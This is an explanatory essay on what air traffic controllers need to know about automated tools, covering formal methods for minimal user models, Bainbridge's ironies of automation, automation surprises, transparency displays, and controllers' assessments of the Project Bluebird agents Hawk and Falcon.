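The automatic change of radar does not affect either result. It swaps "normal on A" and "normal on B", so the first pair in the table leads back to itself.

The first design needs a user model with all four states, and the display has to show which radar is in use. A controller who doesn't know which radar is in use might agree to maintenance, expecting the sound to remain, and lose the whole alert. The second design needs a user model with only two states, full alert and sound only. Its display can leave out changes of radar, because they never move the controller's model to a different state.

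Even in the first design, the controller has to tell the two normal states apart but doesn't have to know that the difference concerns radars. The display could state "maintenance will leave sound only" or "maintenance will leave no alert". In the terms used for the imaginary straight-line alert, this is knowledge of behaviour and of what is currently working. The method gives no reason to teach anything about inner workings unless they make a difference the controller will eventually encounter.

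The result also depends on the task. Suppose that the controller had no say over maintenance and only needed to know what was working at the moment. A display that announced "sound only" or "no alert" when the work started would then be sufficient, and it could hide the radar in both designs. (Even that much information can be missing: maintenance had reduced the conflict alert available to the controller when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in 2002.)

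Degani and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with a machine that always ends up in state 5 after the user presses a button, but may pass through state 2 or state 3 on the way. A user who only has to reach state 5 can ignore the route, but one who must keep the machine out of state 2 has to know beforehand which route it will take. In their autopilot paper, Degani and Heymann suggest that a state to avoid might involve, for example, deploying an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight.

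### Combéfis and full control

Heymann and Degani's merging rule has a gap because it considers only events that can happen in both states of a pair. Suppose the controller can mute the second alert when the alert is using radar A, but the mute button does nothing when the alert is using radar B. The rule still permits merging these two states, since there is no second outcome to compare. The controller's model would then have an augmenting state, in which the mute button sometimes doesn't work.

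Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur, of the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, closed this gap with a stricter requirement called full control. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, separate the events that a user can perceive into commands, which the user chooses to give, and observations, which the machine produces by itself. A model provides full control if two conditions hold at every point the user can reach by following it:

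- The commands that the user believes are available are exactly the ones that are available.
- The observations that the user considers possible include all those that the machine can actually produce.

The second condition is looser because the user doesn't decide when an observation happens. A controller who thinks the alert might change radars loses nothing if it never does, but one who presses a mute button that doesn't work still has the noise and may start to wonder what else is broken. This requirement means the two normal states must stay separate if only one has a working mute button.

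For the transmission, Combéfis and Pecheur's method produces the same five states as Heymann and Degani's. They note that the driver might follow the automatic shifts in low by listening to the engine or watching a dashboard indicator. A well-chosen indicator can reduce what the driver has to remember. For example, a light that came on only in L3 would show when moving the lever would shift the transmission into high, so the driver would no longer need to distinguish L1 from L2.

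Combéfis and Pecheur also tried the method on an air conditioner, which they modelled from its user manual. Their model had 154 states and 885 transitions, and the smallest user model that gave full control had 27 states and 150 transitions. The user could ignore the fan speed, the swinging of the air vents and whether the machine was cooling at that moment. But the user had to know the temperature setting, because the "up" and "down" buttons were not available at every setting.

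They then considered a small change to the description of the machine. If the buttons were always available but had no effect at the ends of the range, the user could control the air conditioner without keeping track of the setting, and the model would shrink further. The second conflict alert is simpler than the first for a similar reason. Manuals have to explain some things only because of choices the designers could have made differently.

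No user model can provide full control of a machine when everything the user has done and seen is consistent with two states that accept different commands. Better training cannot help, because the user has no way to tell which state the machine is in. Engineers have to change the machine or make the difference visible.

Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, defined precisely when a full-control model exists and gave three algorithms for finding the smallest one. He also applied the approach to a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot, a much larger case than the air conditioner. One of the algorithms uses active learning to build the user model gradually. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, explain that if full control is impossible, this algorithm produces counterexamples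 that show where the ambiguity arises. A specific sequence of events that will mislead the operator is probably more useful to a designer than being told only that the interface is inadequate.

Researchers have since applied this kind of formal analysis to other problems. Harrison, Martinie and colleagues examined three software tools, CIRCUS, PVSio-web and IVY, for analyzing safety-critical interfaces during design. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues combined formal models with psychology to study two fatal accidents in which the crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic flight control function.

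Min, Suh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Abstraction Concrete* that designers of interactive systems still lack a conceptual framework for how abstraction shapes interaction. They point out that familiar accounts of interaction do not explicitly represent the abstractions in a user's mental model. Heymann and Degani's user model does represent them, but only for machines whose states an engineer can list.

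### Failures, learned software and imperfect operators

The calculation is only as good as the description it starts from. Degani and colleagues explicitly assume that the machine's behaviour is known, deterministic and possible to model formally, that the tasks are fully specified, and that the user's knowledge can also be modelled formally. Most of these assumptions would be hard to meet for an air traffic control tool.

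Failures that are missing from the description are the most worrying problem, because the method may hide information that would help a controller deal with them. In the second alert design, the controller doesn't need to know which radar is in use. But suppose technicians report that radar A has failed, and the alert cannot switch radars after a failure. The alert has stopped working if it was using radar A, but is unaffected if it was using radar B. The controller now needs to know which radar it was using, and the display no longer shows this.

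An engineer who thought of this failure could add it to the description of the machine and repeat the calculation. The same event would then lead to no alert from one normal state and full alert from the other, so the merging table would keep the two states separate. But no procedure can account for a failure nobody has thought of, so "the least an operator must know" means the least for the machine as its engineers have described it. It would be sensible to let controllers call up details that the calculation leaves out, particularly simple ones such as the source of the data.

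The number of possible states is another difficulty. If a tool may or may not cover each of 20 aircraft, that alone gives more than a million states. Engineers can shorten the list by analysing one aircraft or one pair at a time, but this is safe only if the rest of the traffic doesn't affect the result. Speed, altitude and time also vary continuously. Heymann and Degani left machines with continuous or timed behaviour to future research. Combéfis considered one operator using one machine with a finite number of states, whereas a control centre has many operators and many connected systems.

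Software that learns from data fits the method even less well. A neural network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives exactly the same input, but no controller can take in the input at that level of detail. When two situations look alike on the display, the network may propose a turn in one and a descent in the other, and there may be no short description of the difference. To the controller, the same event then has two possible results. The only user model guaranteed to predict the output would be the network itself, which a controller could not use as a manual.

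The method can still help with the ordinary software around the network. A tool that proposes instructions may be on or off, cover an aircraft or not, and wait for approval or send its instructions directly. A proposal may be current or expired. Engineers design these states, so they can list them. They can then treat the network as a box that produces either a proposal or no proposal, and calculate which of the surrounding states the controller must be able to distinguish. This doesn't assess whether the proposals are good, but it can reveal a display that doesn't show whether the tool is on.

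Combéfis and Pecheur also accept that a machine may have several possible responses, provided that the user can see which one has occurred before the difference affects control. A controller who must approve each proposal doesn't need to predict it, since it appears on the display before anything reaches the aircraft. If the same network sends instructions directly, the aircraft may already be making an unexpected turn when the controller learns about it. The level of automation therefore affects how predictable the software has to be.

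A less ambitious use of the method is to check an existing manual, which need not be the shortest possible. Degani and colleagues did this for the autopilot and found a false statement in its training material. Even an incomplete description of the machine can reveal a contradiction. Finding none is weaker evidence that the manual is correct, because the fault might lie in something the engineers left out of the description.

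Finally, these calculations are for an operator who never forgets a state or misses a signal. In *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis describe full-control models as the understanding that "perfect operators" should achieve, and note that the concept doesn't explain how people achieve it. They study how to teach such a model in parts. The model with the fewest states may also not be the easiest to learn. A controller might struggle to remember five groups of states that have no obvious connection, but easily remember seven that follow from a simple account of how the machine works.

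## The case for knowing how the automation works

The case for teaching controllers how the automation works starts with failures that nobody foresaw, which are therefore missing from the engineers' description of the machine. In 1997, the National Research Council panel gave such failures as a reason for keeping people in the system. Neither an automated system nor its designers can predict everything that may happen in a complex environment, so people must use their experience and judgement to handle the rest.

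The crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in June 1994 involved a failure of this unforeseen kind. According to the National Research Council panel, the autopilot calculated a schedule of vertical speeds from the conditions when it began to level off, and then kept to it. Because of the timing of a simulated engine failure, it continued as if both engines were at full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and crashed. On an ordinary flight, this method produces a smooth level-off, so a pilot could watch it hundreds of times without learning that the autopilot never revises the schedule. A pilot who knew this could have worked out that losing power during the manoeuvre would be dangerous, though perhaps not in the time available.

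A similar problem could arise with a tool that predicts conflicts 15 minutes ahead. Such tools need accurate predictions of each aircraft's path, and *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) gives wind forecasts as one source of error. Suppose the tool applies the same forecast to every aircraft, and the wind from the west is actually 20 knots stronger than forecast. In 15 minutes, each eastbound aircraft will be 5 miles further along than predicted. The tool might predict that one of them will be 8 miles short of a crossing point when a northbound aircraft passes through it, which would keep the two more than 5 miles apart. The eastbound aircraft will actually be only 3 miles short, and the two will come within about 2 miles of each other, but the tool will give no warning until much later.

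Suppose the controller notices that an earlier eastbound flight reached a waypoint ahead of the tool's prediction. A controller who doesn't know about the shared forecast may put this down to that one flight and miss a reason to distrust the predictions for all the eastbound traffic. Knowing how the automation works helps controllers most by letting them use one visible error to anticipate others.

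Experience with the automation is a poor substitute for knowing how it works, because software fails less predictably than machinery. Engineers who test a physical device at two nearby settings can usually assume that it works at the settings in between. The 1998 panel warned that they cannot assume this about software, which may handle two very similar situations correctly and fail in one between them. Knowing the intended logic wouldn't reveal a programming error either, but it might help a controller recognise output that the logic should not have produced.

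### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the person who has to take over from it. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer controls the process while an operator stands by. Bainbridge argued that designers who see people as unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and the automation makes both jobs harder.

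Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet operators take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy attempt to correct it.

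An operator also has to know how the plant behaves to find a new remedy for an unusual problem. People acquire this knowledge by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and they can recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge expected operators to understand little of what they had only heard in a classroom, and to remember even less. The first people to supervise an automated plant often know it well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

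The operator also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer without notice gets no such preparation. A controller who had been supervising automated traffic would be in the same position. If two airliners were eight minutes from meeting, the controller would have to spend some of that time finding out where the other aircraft were.

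Even highly motivated people can monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert them to problems, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The computer can make them faster than a person can and take more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to do even that.

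This is a strong argument for keeping controllers in practice, but a much weaker one for teaching them how the software works. The process that Bainbridge wants operators to keep their knowledge of is the plant the computer controls, and the equivalent in air traffic control is the traffic. A controller could have all of this knowledge, and be ready to separate aircraft by hand immediately, without knowing anything about the algorithm that had been separating them.

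Bainbridge argued that if operators must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to make those decisions using methods and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement begins. Meeting this requirement is mainly up to designers, since teaching controllers a method is little use if they cannot follow it at the console.

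She also accepted that trainers cannot teach operators about unknown properties of a system. They can instead give operators practice in solving unfamiliar problems with the information they have. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back on her paper, argues that specialists tend to treat variability in human performance, including improvisation, as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it.

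### Pilots who didn't know what they didn't know

The clearest evidence that skilled people misunderstand their automation comes from airliner cockpits. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what pilots knew about the flight management system, a computer that plans an airliner's route and can guide the aircraft along it. They found that experienced Boeing 737-300 pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the system's modes, particularly how the modes behaved in unusual conditions such as an aborted take-off. They found similar problems among Airbus A320 pilots. The National Research Council panel noted that some pilots were unaware of these gaps. Pilots who wrongly believe they understand a mode have no reason to look it up or avoid it.

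Researchers call the result an automation surprise, which is when the system does something its operators did not expect. Regulators took the problem seriously after the crew and autopilot of an Airbus A300-600 took conflicting actions and the aircraft crashed at Nagoya in April 1994, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) reports that the organisations consulted frequently described such surprises. It also raises concerns about pilots' understanding of the automation's capabilities, limitations, modes and operating principles.

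Operating principles come close to inner workings, but the team's recommendations were more modest. It wanted manuals and training to explain when pilots should use the autopilot and what makes it engage, disengage or change modes. This is all knowledge of how the autopilot behaves. Most of the knowledge Sarter and Woods found missing was of the same kind. A pilot who knew exactly what each mode did and when it would change could have avoided many surprises without learning how the computer produced that behaviour.

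Controllers have had surprises as well. Sarter and Woods later surveyed controllers who used a computerised system for switching radio and telephone links. According to the National Research Council, 28 of the 58 who responded recalled surprises after someone at another location had reconfigured the system. They learned of the change only when something they tried to do failed. A clear message on the display would have helped them more than an explanation of the switching logic.

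### What the National Research Council recommended

The 1998 panel went further than the FAA team. It described a controller's mental model of an automated function as the answer to "How does it work?" and thought many new systems failed because operators could not answer that question well enough. Operators who don't understand a new system tend to keep some of their old steps because these feel safer, which can cause problems further along. The panel wanted training to cover the algorithms and logic behind the automation, including how it might fail. It also wanted operators to help choose, install and test the equipment, so that they would share the designers' assumptions.

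The National Research Council panel repeated this in its formal recommendations. It advised that people who work with a new system should understand "the logic and algorithms underlying the system" as well as how to operate it, and that training should quickly move on to real-time simulation. It asked for somewhat less for particular tools. It recommended extensive training in the assumptions behind the advice for a set of arrival-planning tools, and training in functions and limitations for systems that warn of collisions on the ground. An assumption such as "the aircraft will descend at its usual speed" is much easier to teach than an algorithm, and a controller can check it against the traffic.

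The panel also wanted to limit how much would depend on this knowledge. For uncertain, risky tasks, it thought the automation should do no more than suggest one preferred action. It wanted controllers to carry out such suggestions themselves, by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review the suggestions.

The panel's model of recovery from failure compares the time a controller needs to restore safety with the time the traffic allows. Automation may reduce the time available by letting aircraft fly closer together, and it may lengthen recovery by leaving the controller less practised and less aware of the traffic. The panel described the resulting curves as plausible but hypothetical, but it recommended that recovery should never depend on skills that are likely to degrade. This is in tension with its recommendation on algorithms, because controllers would rarely use what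 they had learned about an algorithm, and Bainbridge's argument implies that they would soon forget it.

The panel also had weaker evidence for lost skill than its concern might suggest. In 1997, it stated that no laboratory or field study had objectively shown that prolonged use of automation reduced the manual performance of pilots or controllers. It did have reports of temporary loss from both professions. United Airlines had also found that DC-10 first officers failed unexpectedly often when they trained as captains on the less automated Boeing 727. Failures fell after the airline advised later candidates to practice manual flying more. In 1998, the panel wrote that there was "no doubt" that fully automating a function would eventually erode manual skill, but it relied on general research about forgetting rather than on new measurements of controllers.

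### Controllers and failed conflict detection

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own routes and share responsibility for separation, and gave the controllers an aid that detected conflicts. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it than with it.

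These controllers still had their skills, so the result cannot be due to years of lost practice. They had probably left some of the searching to the aid, which is sensible as long as the aid works.

Arathi Sethumadhavan compared different kinds of automation in her doctoral research at Texas Tech University, which she reported in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (2009). As Wood (2009), in *Less automation better for controllers*, describes, she trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator and gave them one of four kinds of help:

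| Automation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Colour-coded the aircraft's altitudes |
| Analysing information | Highlighted possible collisions |
| Choosing an action | Recommended ways to avoid the collisions |
| Carrying out the action | Resolved the collisions automatically |

The simulation froze at random moments, and participants had to recreate each aircraft's position, altitude, heading, destination and call sign from memory. Those with only the colour-coding remembered these details far better than the other groups. When the automation failed, they also detected an approaching collision sooner. Sethumadhavan attributed the other groups' slower detection to their poorer awareness of the traffic.

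She expected one failure to make people more careful, so she gave them another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still had poorer awareness and were slower. Knowing from experience that the tool could fail didn't give them an up-to-date picture of the traffic. Her participants were not working controllers, who might adapt better, but the result counts against the idea that a warning in training would be enough.

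Other experiments suggest that the stage at which a machine helps affects how well controllers work. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) alternated automated and manual control in a simulation. Participants were most aware of the situation when the machine only gathered information. They controlled traffic better when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information for them. The results for gathering information agree with Sethumadhavan's, but those for carrying out actions do not clearly agree, since her participants did badly after failures of that kind of automation. The comparison is loose because Perry and colleagues studied planned changes of control, not unexpected failures.

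These experiments are good evidence that people can miss more when automation fails, and Sethumadhavan's suggests a cause. But they did not test whether knowing how the software works would have prevented the misses. That would require giving two groups the same tool, practice and failure, but teaching only one group how the tool works, as psychologists have done with other machines. Metzger and Parasuraman instead varied whether controllers had a working aid, and Sethumadhavan varied what the automation did.

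If controllers lack knowledge about the traffic, a remedy doesn't have to explain the algorithm. Kim, Borst and Mulder describe a more recent attempt, for controllers who supervise highly automated traffic, in *Situation Awareness Prompts*. A window beside the radar display asks a yes-or-no question, and the controller has to answer before a time bar runs out. The window also keeps score to motivate the controller. The design is meant to keep supervisors ready to take over manually if the automation fails.

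### IFATCA and the core control loop

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has built on Bainbridge's argument. It has a working group on "joint cognitive human-machine systems", a term that means designers should study people, procedures and equipment as one system, instead of designing a tool and then considering its user. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) starts from Bainbridge's observation that more advanced control systems make the human contribution more crucial. It criticises the "left-over" strategy, in which machines do the routine work and people get whatever remains.

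IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) recommends that controllers remain active in the core control loops, which include setting goals, making sense of the traffic, planning and checking. Automation should support them with recommendations and explanations. The group expects controllers to lose skills if tools take over conflict management without keeping them engaged in this way. It also wants designers to plan for tools that fail or mislead, with clear modes, fall-back procedures and displays that let controllers take tasks back quickly. It wants controllers to train for degraded configurations, in which some of their usual tools are missing.

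IFATCA also argues that controllers cannot reasonably take full responsibility for errors by opaque automation whose design and limits they cannot influence. It concludes that designers, manufacturers, regulators and employers should share the responsibility according to their actual control and knowledge. One could instead conclude that controllers should learn enough about the automation to justify holding them responsible.

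Controllers have an obvious interest in keeping their central role, and IFATCA's warnings about lost skill rest more on argument than on measurement. But its demands are practical. It asks for tools that fit controllers' mental models and whose limitations are made clear, and it doesn't ask controllers to study algorithms. A controller could meet its standard by practising regularly without the conflict tool, while knowing only roughly how the tool works.

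### Cost, forgetting and complexity

Training is expensive, and teaching controllers about algorithms leaves less time for handling traffic in a simulator. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. That is uncomfortable for an employer that bought the automation to save money. Supporters of teaching how it works can reply that the most useful facts often take little time to teach, as with the wind forecast in the earlier example, which an instructor can explain in one sentence.

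False alarms are another example. Suppose an alert detects 99.9 percent of dangerous situations but also sounds in about 6 percent of safe ones. If only one situation in a thousand is dangerous, it will give about 60 false alarms for each real danger. The National Research Council panel, which made a similar calculation, suggested telling users that frequent false alarms are inevitable when danger is rare. A controller who has seen the arithmetic is less likely to decide that the alert is broken and ignore it.

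The objection that people forget is more serious, because it follows from Bainbridge's own account of memory. She recommended practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or in a simulator. She noted that a very simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Even brief practice can help. In a flight simulation that the panel describes, researchers returned an automated engine-monitoring task to people for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, their detection of malfunctions was about 66 percent better, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes.

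That experiment refreshed people's attention to the engines rather than their understanding of the software. To keep controllers' knowledge of how the automation works fresh, trainers would need exercises in which that knowledge changes what controllers do. For example, they could feed the conflict tool a bad wind forecast and see which controllers start checking the other eastbound flights. Trainers can design these exercises only for faults they know about, but they can choose faults the controllers have never seen.

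Some software is too complicated to teach at all. The panel observed that a programmer commonly has to work on even a small program for a year before being trusted to improve it alone. Controllers don't have a year to spend this way, and even a year might not be enough to understand a neural network. Bainbridge would use methods that people can follow and accept some loss of efficiency. But if the more complicated tool prevents more conflicts than the simple one, choosing the simple one also gives up some safety.

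The usual compromise is to teach a simplified account. The panel warned that people who easily understand part of a system may become overconfident about the rest. A controller who has learned that the conflict tool "uses the forecast wind" may trust it completely on a calm day, even though it is using an out-of-date flight plan. A simplified account could therefore leave controllers unaware of gaps in their knowledge, as Sarter and Woods found with pilots. Trainers could reduce this risk by including cases in which the account gives the wrong answer, so that controllers learn the limits of both the account and the tool.

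## The case for showing the machine's reasons in terms of traffic

In training, controllers learn a simplified, general account of a conflict tool. But when the tool proposes an instruction for an aircraft, the controller has to decide whether to send that instruction to that aircraft within the next minute or so. Some researchers argue that controllers can make this decision without memorising the tool's functions or studying its algorithm, provided that the tool shows the reason for the particular proposal. The reason should be in terms controllers already use, such as which aircraft is in the way, at what altitude, and how close it will come.

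The tool described earlier proposed a descent to 34,000 feet because nobody had entered another aircraft's climb to that altitude. If the tool also highlighted every aircraft it took into account, and the climbing aircraft had no highlight, the controller who had cleared the climb a minute earlier could see that the tool had missed it. The controller could notice this even after forgetting that the tool can't account for instructions nobody has entered.

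A display that explains the machine's proposals in terms of traffic leaves controllers with much less to remember than a course on algorithms, because the information appears when they need it. It also draws on knowledge of traffic, which controllers use all day. But controllers need time to read the display, and the reason it shows may not be what produced the proposal.

### Three levels of transparency

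Transparency is the degree to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided it into three levels. They worked with the US Army Research Laboratory, which studies how soldiers use robots and other agents, meaning programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Applied to a proposed descent, they might look like this:

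| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | Descend to 34,000 feet to avoid a conflict |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Another airliner is crossing at 35,000 feet, and traffic on the left rules out a turn |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | The two will be 1,000 feet apart when they cross, if the descent starts within two minutes |

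In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't think transparency has to work that way, because an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. This is a problem for the case for showing reasons, since they would leave out the level that contains the reasons.

They also don't expect trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They want people to accept the agent's proposals when they are right and override them when they are wrong, so a survey in which operators report more trust doesn't show that a display works. They do expect workload to rise because there is more to read, although software can offset some of this by doing projections that the operator would otherwise do mentally.

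In later simulations, Chen, Barnes and colleagues tested the model with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers and a planning system for several unmanned vehicles. People performed better as the agents became more transparent, and considered them more trustworthy. The improvement in performance is the more important result, but it may be smaller for controllers, whose own picture of the traffic already gives them much of the information the second level would provide.

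The model specifies what kinds of information to show but not how to show them. A designer could fill the second level with the numerical score an algorithm gave each possible manoeuvre, which would mean little to most controllers. The designer could instead draw the traffic that rules out each manoeuvre.

### Drawing the safe manoeuvres

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design about 1990 for industrial plants. Designers who use it identify the limits that the physical world and the purpose of the work impose on any solution, whether a person or a machine finds it, and draw those limits on the display. To find the limits, they describe the work at five levels, from its overall purpose down to the position and condition of each object. The level above something explains why it matters, and the level below explains how it comes about.

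Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have applied this approach to air traffic. Their solution space diagram shows which headings and speeds are safe for one selected aircraft. The software constructs it as follows:

1. It draws a ring around the selected aircraft. Each point in the ring stands for a velocity the aircraft could fly. The direction from the centre gives the heading, and the distance from the centre gives the speed, so the inner and outer edges are the slowest and fastest possible speeds.
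2. It takes a neighbouring aircraft at the same altitude, imagines a circle of 5 nautical miles around it, and draws two lines from the selected aircraft that just touch this circle. The lines form a wedge. If the selected aircraft's motion relative to its neighbour points into the wedge, the two will lose separation unless one of them changes course or speed.
3. It shifts the wedge by the neighbour's own velocity, which converts relative motion into actual headings and speeds.
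4. It shades the part of the ring that the shifted wedge covers, and repeats the process for every other neighbour.

An arrow shows the selected aircraft's present velocity. If its tip is in a shaded area, there is a conflict, and any unshaded point is a safe alternative velocity.

The sine of the angle between the wedge's centre line and either edge is 5 divided by the distance to the neighbour in miles. At 10 miles this angle is 30 degrees, so a nearby aircraft blocks a large part of the ring. The two airliners that were 64 and 66 miles from their crossing point are about 92 miles apart, so the angle is about 3.1 degrees. The first airliner's relative motion is 0.9 degrees from the centre line, well inside the wedge. At its current speed, it could leave the wedge by turning about 4.5 degrees away from the other airliner to pass farther in front, or about 8 degrees the other way to pass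 behind.

The diagram leaves that choice to the controller, who may know that the pilot wants a shorter route or that the next sector is busy. It would look the same whichever program had made the proposal, so it doesn't really explain the software. This helps when the program is hard to understand. A controller can check a neural network's proposed turn by seeing whether it falls in an unshaded area, without learning why the network chose it. The check is limited because the shading assumes that neighbouring aircraft keep their present course and speed.

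*Solution space path planning* (2026) extends the idea from displays to software by presenting a real-time path-planning algorithm for en route control.

### An experiment with false positions

A controller cannot use a diagram to spot a bad proposal if both depend on the same bad data, unless something else on the display shows the discrepancy. In 2017, the Delft researchers published an experiment on this problem. Their diagram used the positions that aircraft broadcast, while the symbols on the main display used radar. Field studies had found differences of up to 7.5 miles between the two sources. If an aircraft's broadcast position lags behind its real one, the software shades the wrong part of the ring, and an area that looks safe may lead to a loss of separation.

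The participants were 16 students and staff who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. Eight used a version with explicit links. Clicking a shaded area highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its shaded area. The other eight had to work out the connections from the shapes.

Each participant supervised four measured runs, with simple or complex traffic and with or without a fault. About 11 aircraft were in the sector at a time, and the simulation ran at three times normal speed. In each run, the software made four proposals, which it would carry out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected them. In the faulty runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its real one, which made three of the four proposals wrong. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the participant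 named the aircraft and described the error.

In complex traffic, the group with links diagnosed the fault more often (p = 0.046, so a difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20). With eight people in each group and many measures, this is fairly weak evidence. The links did not significantly change how many wrong proposals people rejected, and both groups accepted many of them. Some participants noticed a mismatch but thought the aircraft was off to one side rather than farther ahead. They concluded that the proposal was inefficient, accepted and adjusted it, then had to intervene again later.

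Acceptance was also a poor measure of agreement because the simulator let participants control an aircraft only after it had received a proposal. Ten of the 16, including most of those with links, pressed "accept" or "reject" mainly to gain control, whether or not there was a fault. In the runs without a fault, participants gave about 55 percent more commands than necessary, compared with about 20 percent more in the faulty runs.

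The researchers concluded that the links had mainly encouraged people to take over, probably by showing them more solutions than the one on offer. In simple traffic with a fault, people with links did inspect more diagrams and take longer to respond. But they gave slightly fewer commands overall than the other group, though not significantly so, which makes it hard to blame the links for all the intervention. The rule about who could control which aircraft also gave people an unusual reason to intervene. Working controllers might behave differently, particularly if the proposals resembled their own solutions. (Researchers call this match strategic conformance, and the European MAHALO project later tested it.)

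A display that shows every safe manoeuvre will still tend to lead controllers to disagree with a tool that proposes one. Disagreeing is useful when the proposal is wrong but slows them down when it is right. Training may affect how much it helps or delays them. Only three participants found what the researchers considered the quickest way to use the links, which was to start from the shaded areas near the proposed manoeuvre, and two of those three rejected most of the wrong proposals.

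Borst, Visser and colleagues, also at Delft, have asked whether ecological displays might also help people build expertise. In earlier studies of process control, students gained skill and knowledge while using such a display for six months. If controllers did too, the display would address part of Bainbridge's worry about people who supervise a process they no longer practise.

### Project Bluebird's two agents

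Project Bluebird is trying to make software agents' decisions understandable to working controllers. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en route air traffic control in the UK. The partners test their agents in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of British airspace based on operational data. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), controllers can watch an agent work in the simulation, question it, intervene and replay the run.

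*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training material. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising altitude. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and altitudes. It adjusts all the paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies them and keeps the better variations.

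Instructors from NATS's training college graded the agents as they would trainees, on three half-hour exercises that the developers had not seen. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only at coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed), and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. In August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory at coordination, planning and controlling, but still not at safety.

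The assessors' comments on safety mention no actual loss of separation by either agent. But trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft 5 miles apart even if no further instruction follows, for example because the radio fails. An assessor counted six instances where Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction. Software that always turns aircraft just in time could therefore have a perfect record of separation and still fail the exam. Someone who saw only the record might think the controllers' objections were a matter of personal preference.

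### What controllers made of the agents' reasons

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon with explanations on the display. The team chose the explanations after discussions with controllers. When someone selected an aircraft, the display marked the relevant aircraft, meaning the traffic that limits what the selected one can safely and efficiently do. It also showed the agent's plan, if there was one, and a running list of recent instructions.

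The two agents find this information differently. Hawk marks any aircraft that might lose separation with the selected one. It plans only its next instruction, so the display cannot show a longer plan. Controllers have to judge from past instructions whether Hawk behaves as if it had one. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the most efficient path and identifies the traffic that affects it. It then adds the traffic that affects those aircraft, and so on, and plans all of their paths together. The display draws these paths as lines.

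Controllers thought aloud as they watched the agents. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers judged Hawk too cautious, since the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would take five minutes to gain a mile. Without the marking, they would have seen an unnecessary instruction but might not have known what prompted it. In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own route. The display didn't explain why, and the controllers were baffled.

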